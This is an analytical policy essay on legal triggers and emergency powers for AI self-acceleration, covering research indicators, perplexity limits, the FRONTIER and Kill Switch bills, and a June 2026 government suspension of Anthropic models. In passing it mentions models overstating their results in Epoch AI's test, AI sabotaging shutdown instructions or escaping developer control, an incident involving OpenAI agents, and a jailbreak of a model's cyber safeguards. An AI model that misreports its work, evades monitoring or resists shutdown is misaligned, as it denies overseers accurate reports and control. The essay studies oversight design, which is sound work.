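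But a trigger based on training compute would have missed the best-documented acceleration so far. After eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, METR's evaluators concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. How a company divides its computing power may be more informative. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that as AI does more of the research, companies may use more of their machines to run their own models.

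The share of code written by AI is also easy to count. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic it rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated in a post that even a 90 percent share would probably make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Programming is only part of the job. If it takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the other 60 percent remains, so the researcher gets at most 1/0.6 (about 1.7) times as much done.

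The share of research led by AI is closer to what the invented law with the 60 percent trigger measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put it at 26 percent in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even with perfect ratings, the share could mislead because AI changes which work people choose to do, as a commenter on the Redwood Research blog argued about measures of this type. If a company's models run 500 routine experiments that nobody would have run by hand, the share rises, although the important research may be no faster.

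METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need for tasks at which a model succeeds, say, half the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this length doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. This fast growth makes measurement errors less serious, since an error of a factor of two would shift the trigger date by only about four months. A harder problem is that test tasks are tidier than real research, which has vaguer aims and slower feedback.

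The speed of algorithmic progress is how much less computing power companies need each year to reach the same benchmark score. This measure comes closest to measuring acceleration, but it does not show whether AI caused the acceleration. A capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has the same weakness. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index to April 2024, and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete to October 2024. Both roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code at the time, so a trigger based on speed would probably have fired without any self-acceleration.

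The scale of such an index is also open to dispute. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but not measure how much better one is than another. If so, a rise from 140 to 150 may be a bigger or smaller advance than one from 150 to 160, and a company could argue in court that "twice as fast" has no clear meaning.

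The last candidate is a reported incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in some way. People can see that something went wrong without a statistical model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would count attempts by AI systems to subvert research, but they note that this first requires a definition of such an attempt and a means of detecting it. A company that monitors its systems well would report more incidents than a careless one. Incidents also tend to come late, like a bank's loss of capital. And a model can escape its developers' control even when progress is not accelerating.

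### What a 25 percent trigger would have done

The hypothetical law's 60 percent threshold is well above Anthropic's figure. Suppose legislators had instead chosen 25 percent and applied it to whichever indicator they preferred.

| Indicator | Figure in 2026 | Above 25 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code written by AI, Anthropic | Over 80 percent in May | Yes |
| Share of research led by AI, Anthropic | 26 percent in August | Yes, by one point |
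| Share of code changes that needed no human steering or contribution, Google DeepMind | About 12 percent in October | No |
| Share of a human invention's benefit that AI matched, Epoch AI | 15 percent and 2 percent in October | No |
| Increase in the speed of progress, Anthropic | 10 to 190 percent in October | Depends on the method |
| Increase in the speed of progress, Google DeepMind | None of significance in October | No |

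The Google DeepMind figures come from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. It attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. Both statements could be true, since AI could contribute a lot while progress continues at its old pace. But a regulator who had only the interview might have ordered a freeze that the October report did not justify.

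Epoch AI set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. This need not contradict Anthropic's 26 percent, because AI can lead a lot of ordinary research before it can make an important discovery. Globaia, summarising METR's assessment, reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. However, the models in Epoch AI's test overstated their results, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's figure, since it relies on its models' own ratings.

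Estimates of how much Anthropic has sped up vary widely. Lorica notes that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

A company facing a freeze because of one percentage point would have good grounds to sue. If Anthropic had rated a random sample of 1,000 tasks, the 26 percent would have a margin of error of about 2.7 points from chance alone, so the true share could easily be below 25. Reducing the margin to one point would take a sample of about 7,400 tasks, and even a larger sample would not correct for biased raters. The invented law waits for a second quarter above the threshold, which protects against a chance result.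 But Anthropic's share rose by 25 points in about five months, so the research could change a great deal during the wait.

Legislators could combine indicators. Suppose each of two indicators catches 80 percent of real accelerations and gives a false alarm in 20 percent of the other cases. If their errors are unrelated, a trigger that requires both will catch 64 percent of real accelerations, with false alarms in 4 percent of the other cases. A trigger that requires either one will catch 96 percent, with false alarms in 36 percent. Indicators that rely on the same company's records will tend to be wrong together, so combining them would help less. Still, requiring both a high share of AI-led research and a measured speed-up would have prevented a false alarm in 2024.

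### Limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's internal figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to give a probability to every token that might come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over n tokens

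perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

The part inside the brackets is called the loss. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means it was as unsure on average as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal therefore has an indicator and a rough condition for crossing a limit, but no trigger level or decision-maker.

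Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but named three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that loss leaves out the progress models make through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared two OpenAI models, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

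OpenAI's own perplexity figures support this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though OpenAI released GPT-5.2 almost three years later and its models improved enormously in that time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that when perplexity stays the same, publicly downloadable models improve 52 percent as fast as the best such models do overall, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a strict cap on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a cap leads companies to put more effort into the later stages of training.

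Kaplan's second objection is that perplexity is easy to game, since a company can change its training to worsen the loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some tokens that do occur. Auditors would catch that trick easily, but they might find it much harder to judge a company that had changed how it divides text into tokens and claimed a technical reason.

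Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He would track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up research. Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods under a cap and could use them all at once when it ended. They still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would slow progress somewhat and others could improve the standard later.

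A more basic problem with using perplexity as the indicator in a law on self-acceleration is that it measures what a company has built, not whether people or AI systems did the research. It could show that progress had sped up, but a regulator would need a second indicator to know why.

### Why fixed numbers age

California's legislature passed a bill with a fixed threshold, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required safety precautions for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

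His objection has grown stronger since. The Institute for Progress estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, if a model cost $100 million to train in 2024, training an equally capable one two years later would cost about $1 million at the same prices, and the bill would not cover it. Meanwhile, as companies spend more on training, the $100 million threshold would cover models that legislators in 2024 might have considered routine. The bill would have let a state agency revise the threshold for the number of operations starting in 2027, but the dollar threshold could have changed only with inflation.

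California's later law, SB 53, still uses 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covers. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change them.

An automatic trigger could avoid some of this by using a moving baseline, for example by firing when progress is twice as fast as a year earlier. But a steady acceleration could fail to set off the trigger. If progress became 50 percent faster every year, it would never be twice as fast as the year before, yet after four years it would be about five times as fast as at the start. A fixed baseline, such as the average pace from 2022 to 2024, would detect this as long as developers could still compare new and old models on the same tests. They often can't, because new models soon get almost every question right.

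### Who holds the data

Companies use their newest models internally first, so most of the evidence about AI research exists only in their own records. Existing laws give governments a little of it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours.

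The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but many developers have signed it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities signatories should consider when assessing risk. But the main report on each model is due when the company puts the model on the European market, and the company could use the model for its own research long before that.

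Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report. A company could comply with all of them without revealing what share of its research is led by AI. The invented law would therefore need its own reporting duty. It would also need common definitions, because Anthropic measures work "led by AI" while Google DeepMind measures code changes made without human steering.

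Because some of these data are commercially sensitive, Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments collect indicators confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. They suggest starting with incidents, the division of computing power and the use of AI in important research decisions. Industry totals would help a government see an acceleration coming, but a trigger that freezes one company at a time would need data on each company.

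### How a trigger discourages disclosure

Anthropic and OpenAI can publish figures on automation today partly because those figures do not trigger a freeze. Even so, Anthropic withheld a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this withholding, but readers still could not check the evidence.

An example from the same assessment period shows how a company may describe a number close to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. In a private version that METR read, the central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic thought its estimate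 was more likely too high than too low, so its public statement was defensible. But if a law had started a freeze at 2, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would have been worth a great deal of money.

Current fines would not outweigh that. A company gains by hiding a result if the freeze would cost it more than the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. The RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. With a 50 percent chance of detection, a company would gain by hiding any result that would trigger a freeze costing it more than $500,000. The Act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and a company at that threshold takes in $500,000 in about nine hours.

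A company could also stop measuring, so the law would have to require it to keep records that others can inspect. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Such evaluators could also verify a trigger, provided the company could not dismiss them for reporting bad news. A milder first response, such as the 60-day freeze, would give a company less reason to hide its figures. The law could also treat a missing or unverifiable figure as above the threshold. A company that withheld records would then face the freeze, but so would an honest company with poor records.

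## Standby powers that someone must activate

An automatic trigger has to be precise enough to survive a lawsuit, and nobody has yet found an indicator of AI self-acceleration that precise. A standby power can have a vaguer trigger because an official weighs the evidence before activating it.

Most standby-power laws follow the same steps. The legislature describes the trigger, which lawyers call the predicate. When an official thinks the trigger has been met, she records that finding with her evidence and issues an order to the people concerned. The order expires on a set date unless she renews it, and she must lift it earlier if the danger passes. While it is in force, those people can ask a hearing officer or a court to review it.

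### An emergency order, step by step

The most detailed American proposal is section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary would have to find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence.

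| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The company receives a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| By day 10 | The company may request an expedited hearing |
| Within 30 days of the request | The Secretary holds the hearing and decides |
| Day 45 at the latest | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| The next 90 days | The final order applies |
| Before the final order lapses | The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days after a new finding based on current facts |

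A provisional order and one final order could therefore last a total of 135 days, and the bill does not limit the number of renewals. Before a provisional order, the company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. If the provisional order lapses before a final one replaces it, the Secretary cannot issue another against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

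At the hearing, the Secretary must give the company all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary also makes the decision, which weakens this protection. Except on constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until a final one has followed. A federal court in Washington may then set the final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it. In the European budget cases, by contrast, governments kept the benefit of an unlawful decision while the judges deliberated.

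Each order must state the conditions for ending it. The Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the risk has gone, and must respond within 14 days if a company asks for it to be lifted. A company that disobeys faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day. A company just above the bill's revenue threshold for "very large" developers, $5 billion over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day. People who wilfully violate an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

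Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop any other attempt. The clause might have blocked the export-control order against Anthropic in June, unless the administration had given a different reason for it. But if the Secretary would not act, no other federal official could act on these grounds, and the president can dismiss the Secretary at will.

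### Whether acceleration alone would be enough

Suppose a company's models do nearly all of its research, its progress has tripled in speed, and nothing has gone wrong so far. The Secretary would find it hard to order a halt under section 8.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This list does not include fast progress, a gradual loss of human understanding, or one company's growing power over everyone else.

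The Secretary would therefore have to argue that speed will lead to such an incident, for example because nobody can monitor models that improve this fast and one will foreseeably escape and do damage. This argument is easier to make than the word "imminent" suggests, because an imminent catastrophic risk is defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be a year away. The company would reply that Congress must have meant "imminent" to narrow the category, since almost every catastrophic risk would qualify on the literal reading. Since 2024, US courts have decided what such words mean without deferring to the agency. A cautious Secretary might wait for an incident rather than test the argument in court.

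The bill's remedy suits self-acceleration much better than its trigger does. An order can cover a single use of a model, so the Secretary could stop a model from doing AI research without affecting customers' access. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also extends to any later model that the company trains in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. But if the restricted model had already written the code for training its successor, and the training data came from elsewhere, the order might not cover the successor unless the Secretary named it.

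The bill also does not specify what evidence a finding requires. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the department must apply them before the Secretary makes a full finding. Those methods could include indicators of self-acceleration, so that companies would know what to expect. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a Secretary who wanted to keep their discretion would have a reason not to.

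### Other American proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in the same week, after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order anything from slowing a model down to shutting it off, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Defying a shutdown order could bring a penalty of $20 million a day.

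This power responds mainly to harm that has already happened. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the department could act when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and loss of control. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so it apparently would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. It probably would not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research either.

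The bill's most useful part may be the duty to prepare, which would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely. As in the earlier halt example, officials are more likely to order a halt if companies are ready for one. To be ready, a company also needs people who can maintain its systems without AI.

On 19 November, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports. It also includes emergency authority to stop models that pose what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text. If the bill keeps the word "immediate", the power would be even harder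 to use against acceleration that has not yet hurt anyone.

California comes closest to naming self-acceleration explicitly. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations of 18 November would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the recommendations describe as a scenario where a model can design its own successor without human input. It could impose the cap without showing that a disaster was close. But a company whose staff still approved each design could argue that this counted as human input and the cap did not apply, even if AI had done 99 percent of the work.

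The July text of the federal FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives California's SB 53 as an example of the laws the bill targets. The restrictions do not mention emergency shutdowns, so California might keep its planned shutdown power but lose much of the information it would need to decide when to use it. According to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a revised version of the bill would instead set a federal minimum for state laws.

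### The power that Europe already has

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation by sending an alert.

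Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers legally binding. A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Systemic risk under the Act includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public safety or society as a whole, so the Commission need not show that disaster is imminent. It could argue that a model able to automate AI research poses such a risk. But the Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. Even if the Commission withdrew a model from the European market, the company, especially one based in California, could keep using it to build its next model. Article 93 also sets no expiry date for restrictions.

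| Power | What an official must find | Would acceleration alone be enough? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Probably not | Bill in a House committee, revised text awaited |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Catastrophic harm from a deployed model | No | Bill introduced in the House |
| SAFE AI Act | A serious and immediate danger | Probably not | Outline only |
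| California's shutdown power | An emergency | Unclear | Recommendation |
| California's cap | Recursive self-improvement | Yes, if AI needs no human input | Recommendation |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | For risk reduction, serious concern about a systemic risk | Possibly, for models on the market | Law, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

None of the American powers is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of her revised bill on 19 November but had yet to release the full text. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

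California Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Governor Newsom vetoed a "kill switch" in 2024 and revived the idea only this September (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

### A power that ministers left alone

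Passing such a law does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an act of Parliament can do. They may make them only if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, the need is urgent, and existing laws are too slow or too weak to deal with it. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them.

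The government did not use the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic, although this seemed to be the kind of disaster the Act was for. Instead, Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week in March 2020, and ministers imposed the lockdown in England under a public health law from 1984. The government said it had known about the virus long enough to pass ordinary legislation, so a court might not accept that the emergency powers applied.

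The choice also let ministers avoid the stricter controls. Under the 1984 law they could impose the lockdown on 26 March without a prior vote, and the House of Commons did not vote on it until 4 May. Officials may well choose a loosely supervised power over a closely supervised one, even if legislators wrote the closely supervised one for exactly that situation.

The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause prevents most such detours, but it doesn't address the other British difficulty, which was that a danger everyone had seen coming no longer seemed to qualify as a legal emergency. AI self-acceleration would probably build up over months and be visible in figures that companies publish themselves. By the time it was plainly dangerous, a company could argue that nothing had suddenly changed and that Congress had had plenty of time to legislate.

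### A power that Nixon said he would not use

Congress made the opposite mistake with the Economic Stabilization Act of 1970, which allowed the president to freeze prices, rents, wages and salaries. Richard Nixon opposed such controls and said he did not intend to use the power. The Democrats who controlled Congress could give it to him at little apparent risk and blame him for inflation if he did not use it. The law required no finding about the state of the economy before a general freeze.

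On 15 August 1971, exactly a year after signing the law, Nixon announced a 90-day nationwide freeze on wages and prices. Inflation was only about 4.5 percent, but unemployment was near 6 percent and he faced an election the next year. The freeze was popular. Controls continued in various forms until the law expired in April 1974, when consumer prices were rising by about 10 percent a year.

The episode shows that a standby power can work fast, since Nixon needed no new law and the freeze began at once. It also shows that legislators cannot rely on the known views of the person who holds the power, because those views may change as an election approaches, or someone else may take office. An administration that now opposes slowing AI could one day use an emergency power broadly, or use it against a company it dislikes. Section 8 would make that harder by requiring a written finding and a hearing,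 neither of which Nixon needed. Still, a Secretary who judges the evidence at the first hearing could keep a company's model out of use for weeks on a weak case before a court looked at the facts.

### Emergencies that nobody ends

Time limits don't always end a power. When Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, four presidential emergencies were still in effect, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. Under the Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency.

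Presidents have kept publishing the notices. About 50 emergencies were in force in 2026, most of them the legal basis for sanctions. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, and his successors renewed it every year. Congress has mostly ignored its duty to consider ending emergencies. The president can veto a resolution to end one, so Congress usually needs two thirds of both houses. In 2019 it voted twice to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border and failed both times to override his veto. Presidents can also put old emergency laws to new uses. Trump based worldwide tariffs on a 1977 sanctions law until the Supreme Court ruled against him in 2026.

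An endless AI freeze seems less likely. Section 8 requires a new finding every 90 days, based on the facts at that time, whereas a president can continue a national emergency with a short notice. Most sanctions also fall on foreigners with little influence in Washington, so few members of Congress have a reason to object to another year of them. A frozen AI company would have lawyers, investors and customers pressing to end the freeze from the first day. That pressure also makes it more likely that the Secretary will never issue the order.

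### Why an official might wait too long

An official with good evidence may still hesitate, because she could be blamed more for acting than for waiting. In the earlier invented example, a halt costs 30 and prevents harm of 60 if the danger is real. If the danger is real with probability p, society gains from a halt when 60p is above 30, so she should act once p exceeds 50 percent.

Her own calculation may differ. If she orders the halt, people will blame her for the full cost of 30 even if she was right, because a disaster she prevents looks much like one that was never coming. If she waits and the disaster happens, they may blame the company for a third of the harm and her for only 40. She will then act only if 40p is above 30, so p must be above 75 percent. Lobbying raises this threshold by drawing attention to what the halt costs. Doubtful evidence lowers p, and the company she might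 halt holds most of the evidence.

The FRONTIER Act tries to counter this with outside auditors. Each very large developer would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safety measures continuously. An auditor that found a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. A Secretary who ignored a written warning would find it much harder to blame the company alone. If her share of the blame for a disaster rose from 40 to the full 60, she would act at 50 percent again.

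Provisional orders also help by letting her learn more before she commits to a full halt. Suppose the first 45 days of a halt cost 10 and show whether the danger is real, and she imposes the remaining cost of 20 only if it is. Acting is then worthwhile for her if 60p is above 10 + 20p, which means p above 25 percent. The ban on repeating a provisional order without new facts weakens this effect somewhat, since she may prefer to save her one attempt until the evidence is better.

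The auditor could hesitate too, because the company it assesses is also its client. The bill gives the auditor a strong reason to speak up, because it can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. But the rules on lawsuits give it a reason to stay quiet. It is immune from most claims for losses when a catastrophic risk materialises, but probably not from a claim by a company that lost money because of a false alarm.

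The duty to refer also leaves the decision to the Secretary, who must consider an emergency order but need not issue one, reply to the auditor or tell Congress why nothing happened. State attorneys general can sign up to receive the auditors' reports, so a Secretary could not count on a warning staying secret, but they cannot issue the order themselves. Requiring the Secretary to publish a reasoned reply within a few days would increase the pressure, although parts of the reply might have to stay confidential.

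Smaller developers fall outside this arrangement. The auditors cover only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which is probably about five companies. A startup that automated its research with borrowed money and had few customers could be subject to an emergency order, but no auditor would be responsible for requesting one.

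## Executive discretion without a purpose-built law

Until Congress creates a standby power, a president who wants to restrain an AI company has to find authority in laws written for something else. Some political thinkers would see an advantage in that, because they argue that emergencies are too varied for any legislature to foresee, and that one person free to act will handle them better than an official who must first satisfy a statute.

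### The case for a free hand

John Locke argued for executive discretion in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He reasoned that legislatures are not always in session, that they are too large to act quickly, and that no law can provide for every accident. If a house is burning, somebody may have to pull down an innocent neighbour's house to stop the fire, even though the law forbids it. Locke therefore argued that the executive should have the power, which he called prerogative, to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it".

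In *Federalist* No. 70 (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended giving executive power to one president instead of a council. He argued that one person can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", while a council may split at a critical moment. He also thought a single president would be easier to hold responsible, because members of a council can blame each other.

In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that Congress and the courts cannot really control a president in a crisis, because they know too little and move too slowly. In October 2008, for example, Congress authorised $700 billion, mainly for the Treasury to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. Within two weeks the Treasury had decided to buy shares in the banks instead. Posner and Vermeule think elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than law does.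 A president who needs public support has to show good faith, perhaps by appointing people from the other party or letting independent experts check the evidence.

The argument for executive discretion suits AI self-acceleration rather well. No available indicator is good enough for an automatic trigger, and nobody knows which remedy would work, but a president with discretion does not have to choose a trigger or a remedy in advance. Secrecy can matter too, since a government that learned how to make a model attack banks would not want to publish the method.

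### What could go wrong

Locke saw that his own proposal was dangerous, because people let a good ruler exceed the law when they trust him, and his successors then claim the same power as a right. If a ruler abused prerogative, Locke thought no judge on earth could settle the matter, and the people had only their right to resist. In 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the framers of the Constitution had suspected emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

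Secrecy also weakens the checks that Hamilton and Posner and Vermeule rely on. Voters can hold one person responsible only if they learn what that person did and on what evidence.

The biggest problem with using executive discretion as an advance commitment is that the president can choose not to act. As in the earlier halt example, companies that expect him to back down may not prepare.

### A voluntary framework

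In the spring of 2026, the US administration was planning to review advanced models before release. President Trump called off a signing ceremony on 21 May because he disliked the text, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the discarded version allowed 90 days for review.

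On 2 June, Trump signed a milder version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order stated that nothing in the section on the framework authorised mandatory licensing of new models. But it left every agency's existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

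### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to find and repair flaws in their own software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

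Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about another matter. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he mentioned a way Amazon researchers had found to get round Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy, whose company is one of Anthropic's largest investors, also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading company's models.

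At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, by the company's account, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued instead, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to the models, wherever that person was, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

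Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He gave no technical details. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an official separately said the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems.

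Anthropic disputed the danger the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the jailbreak as asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

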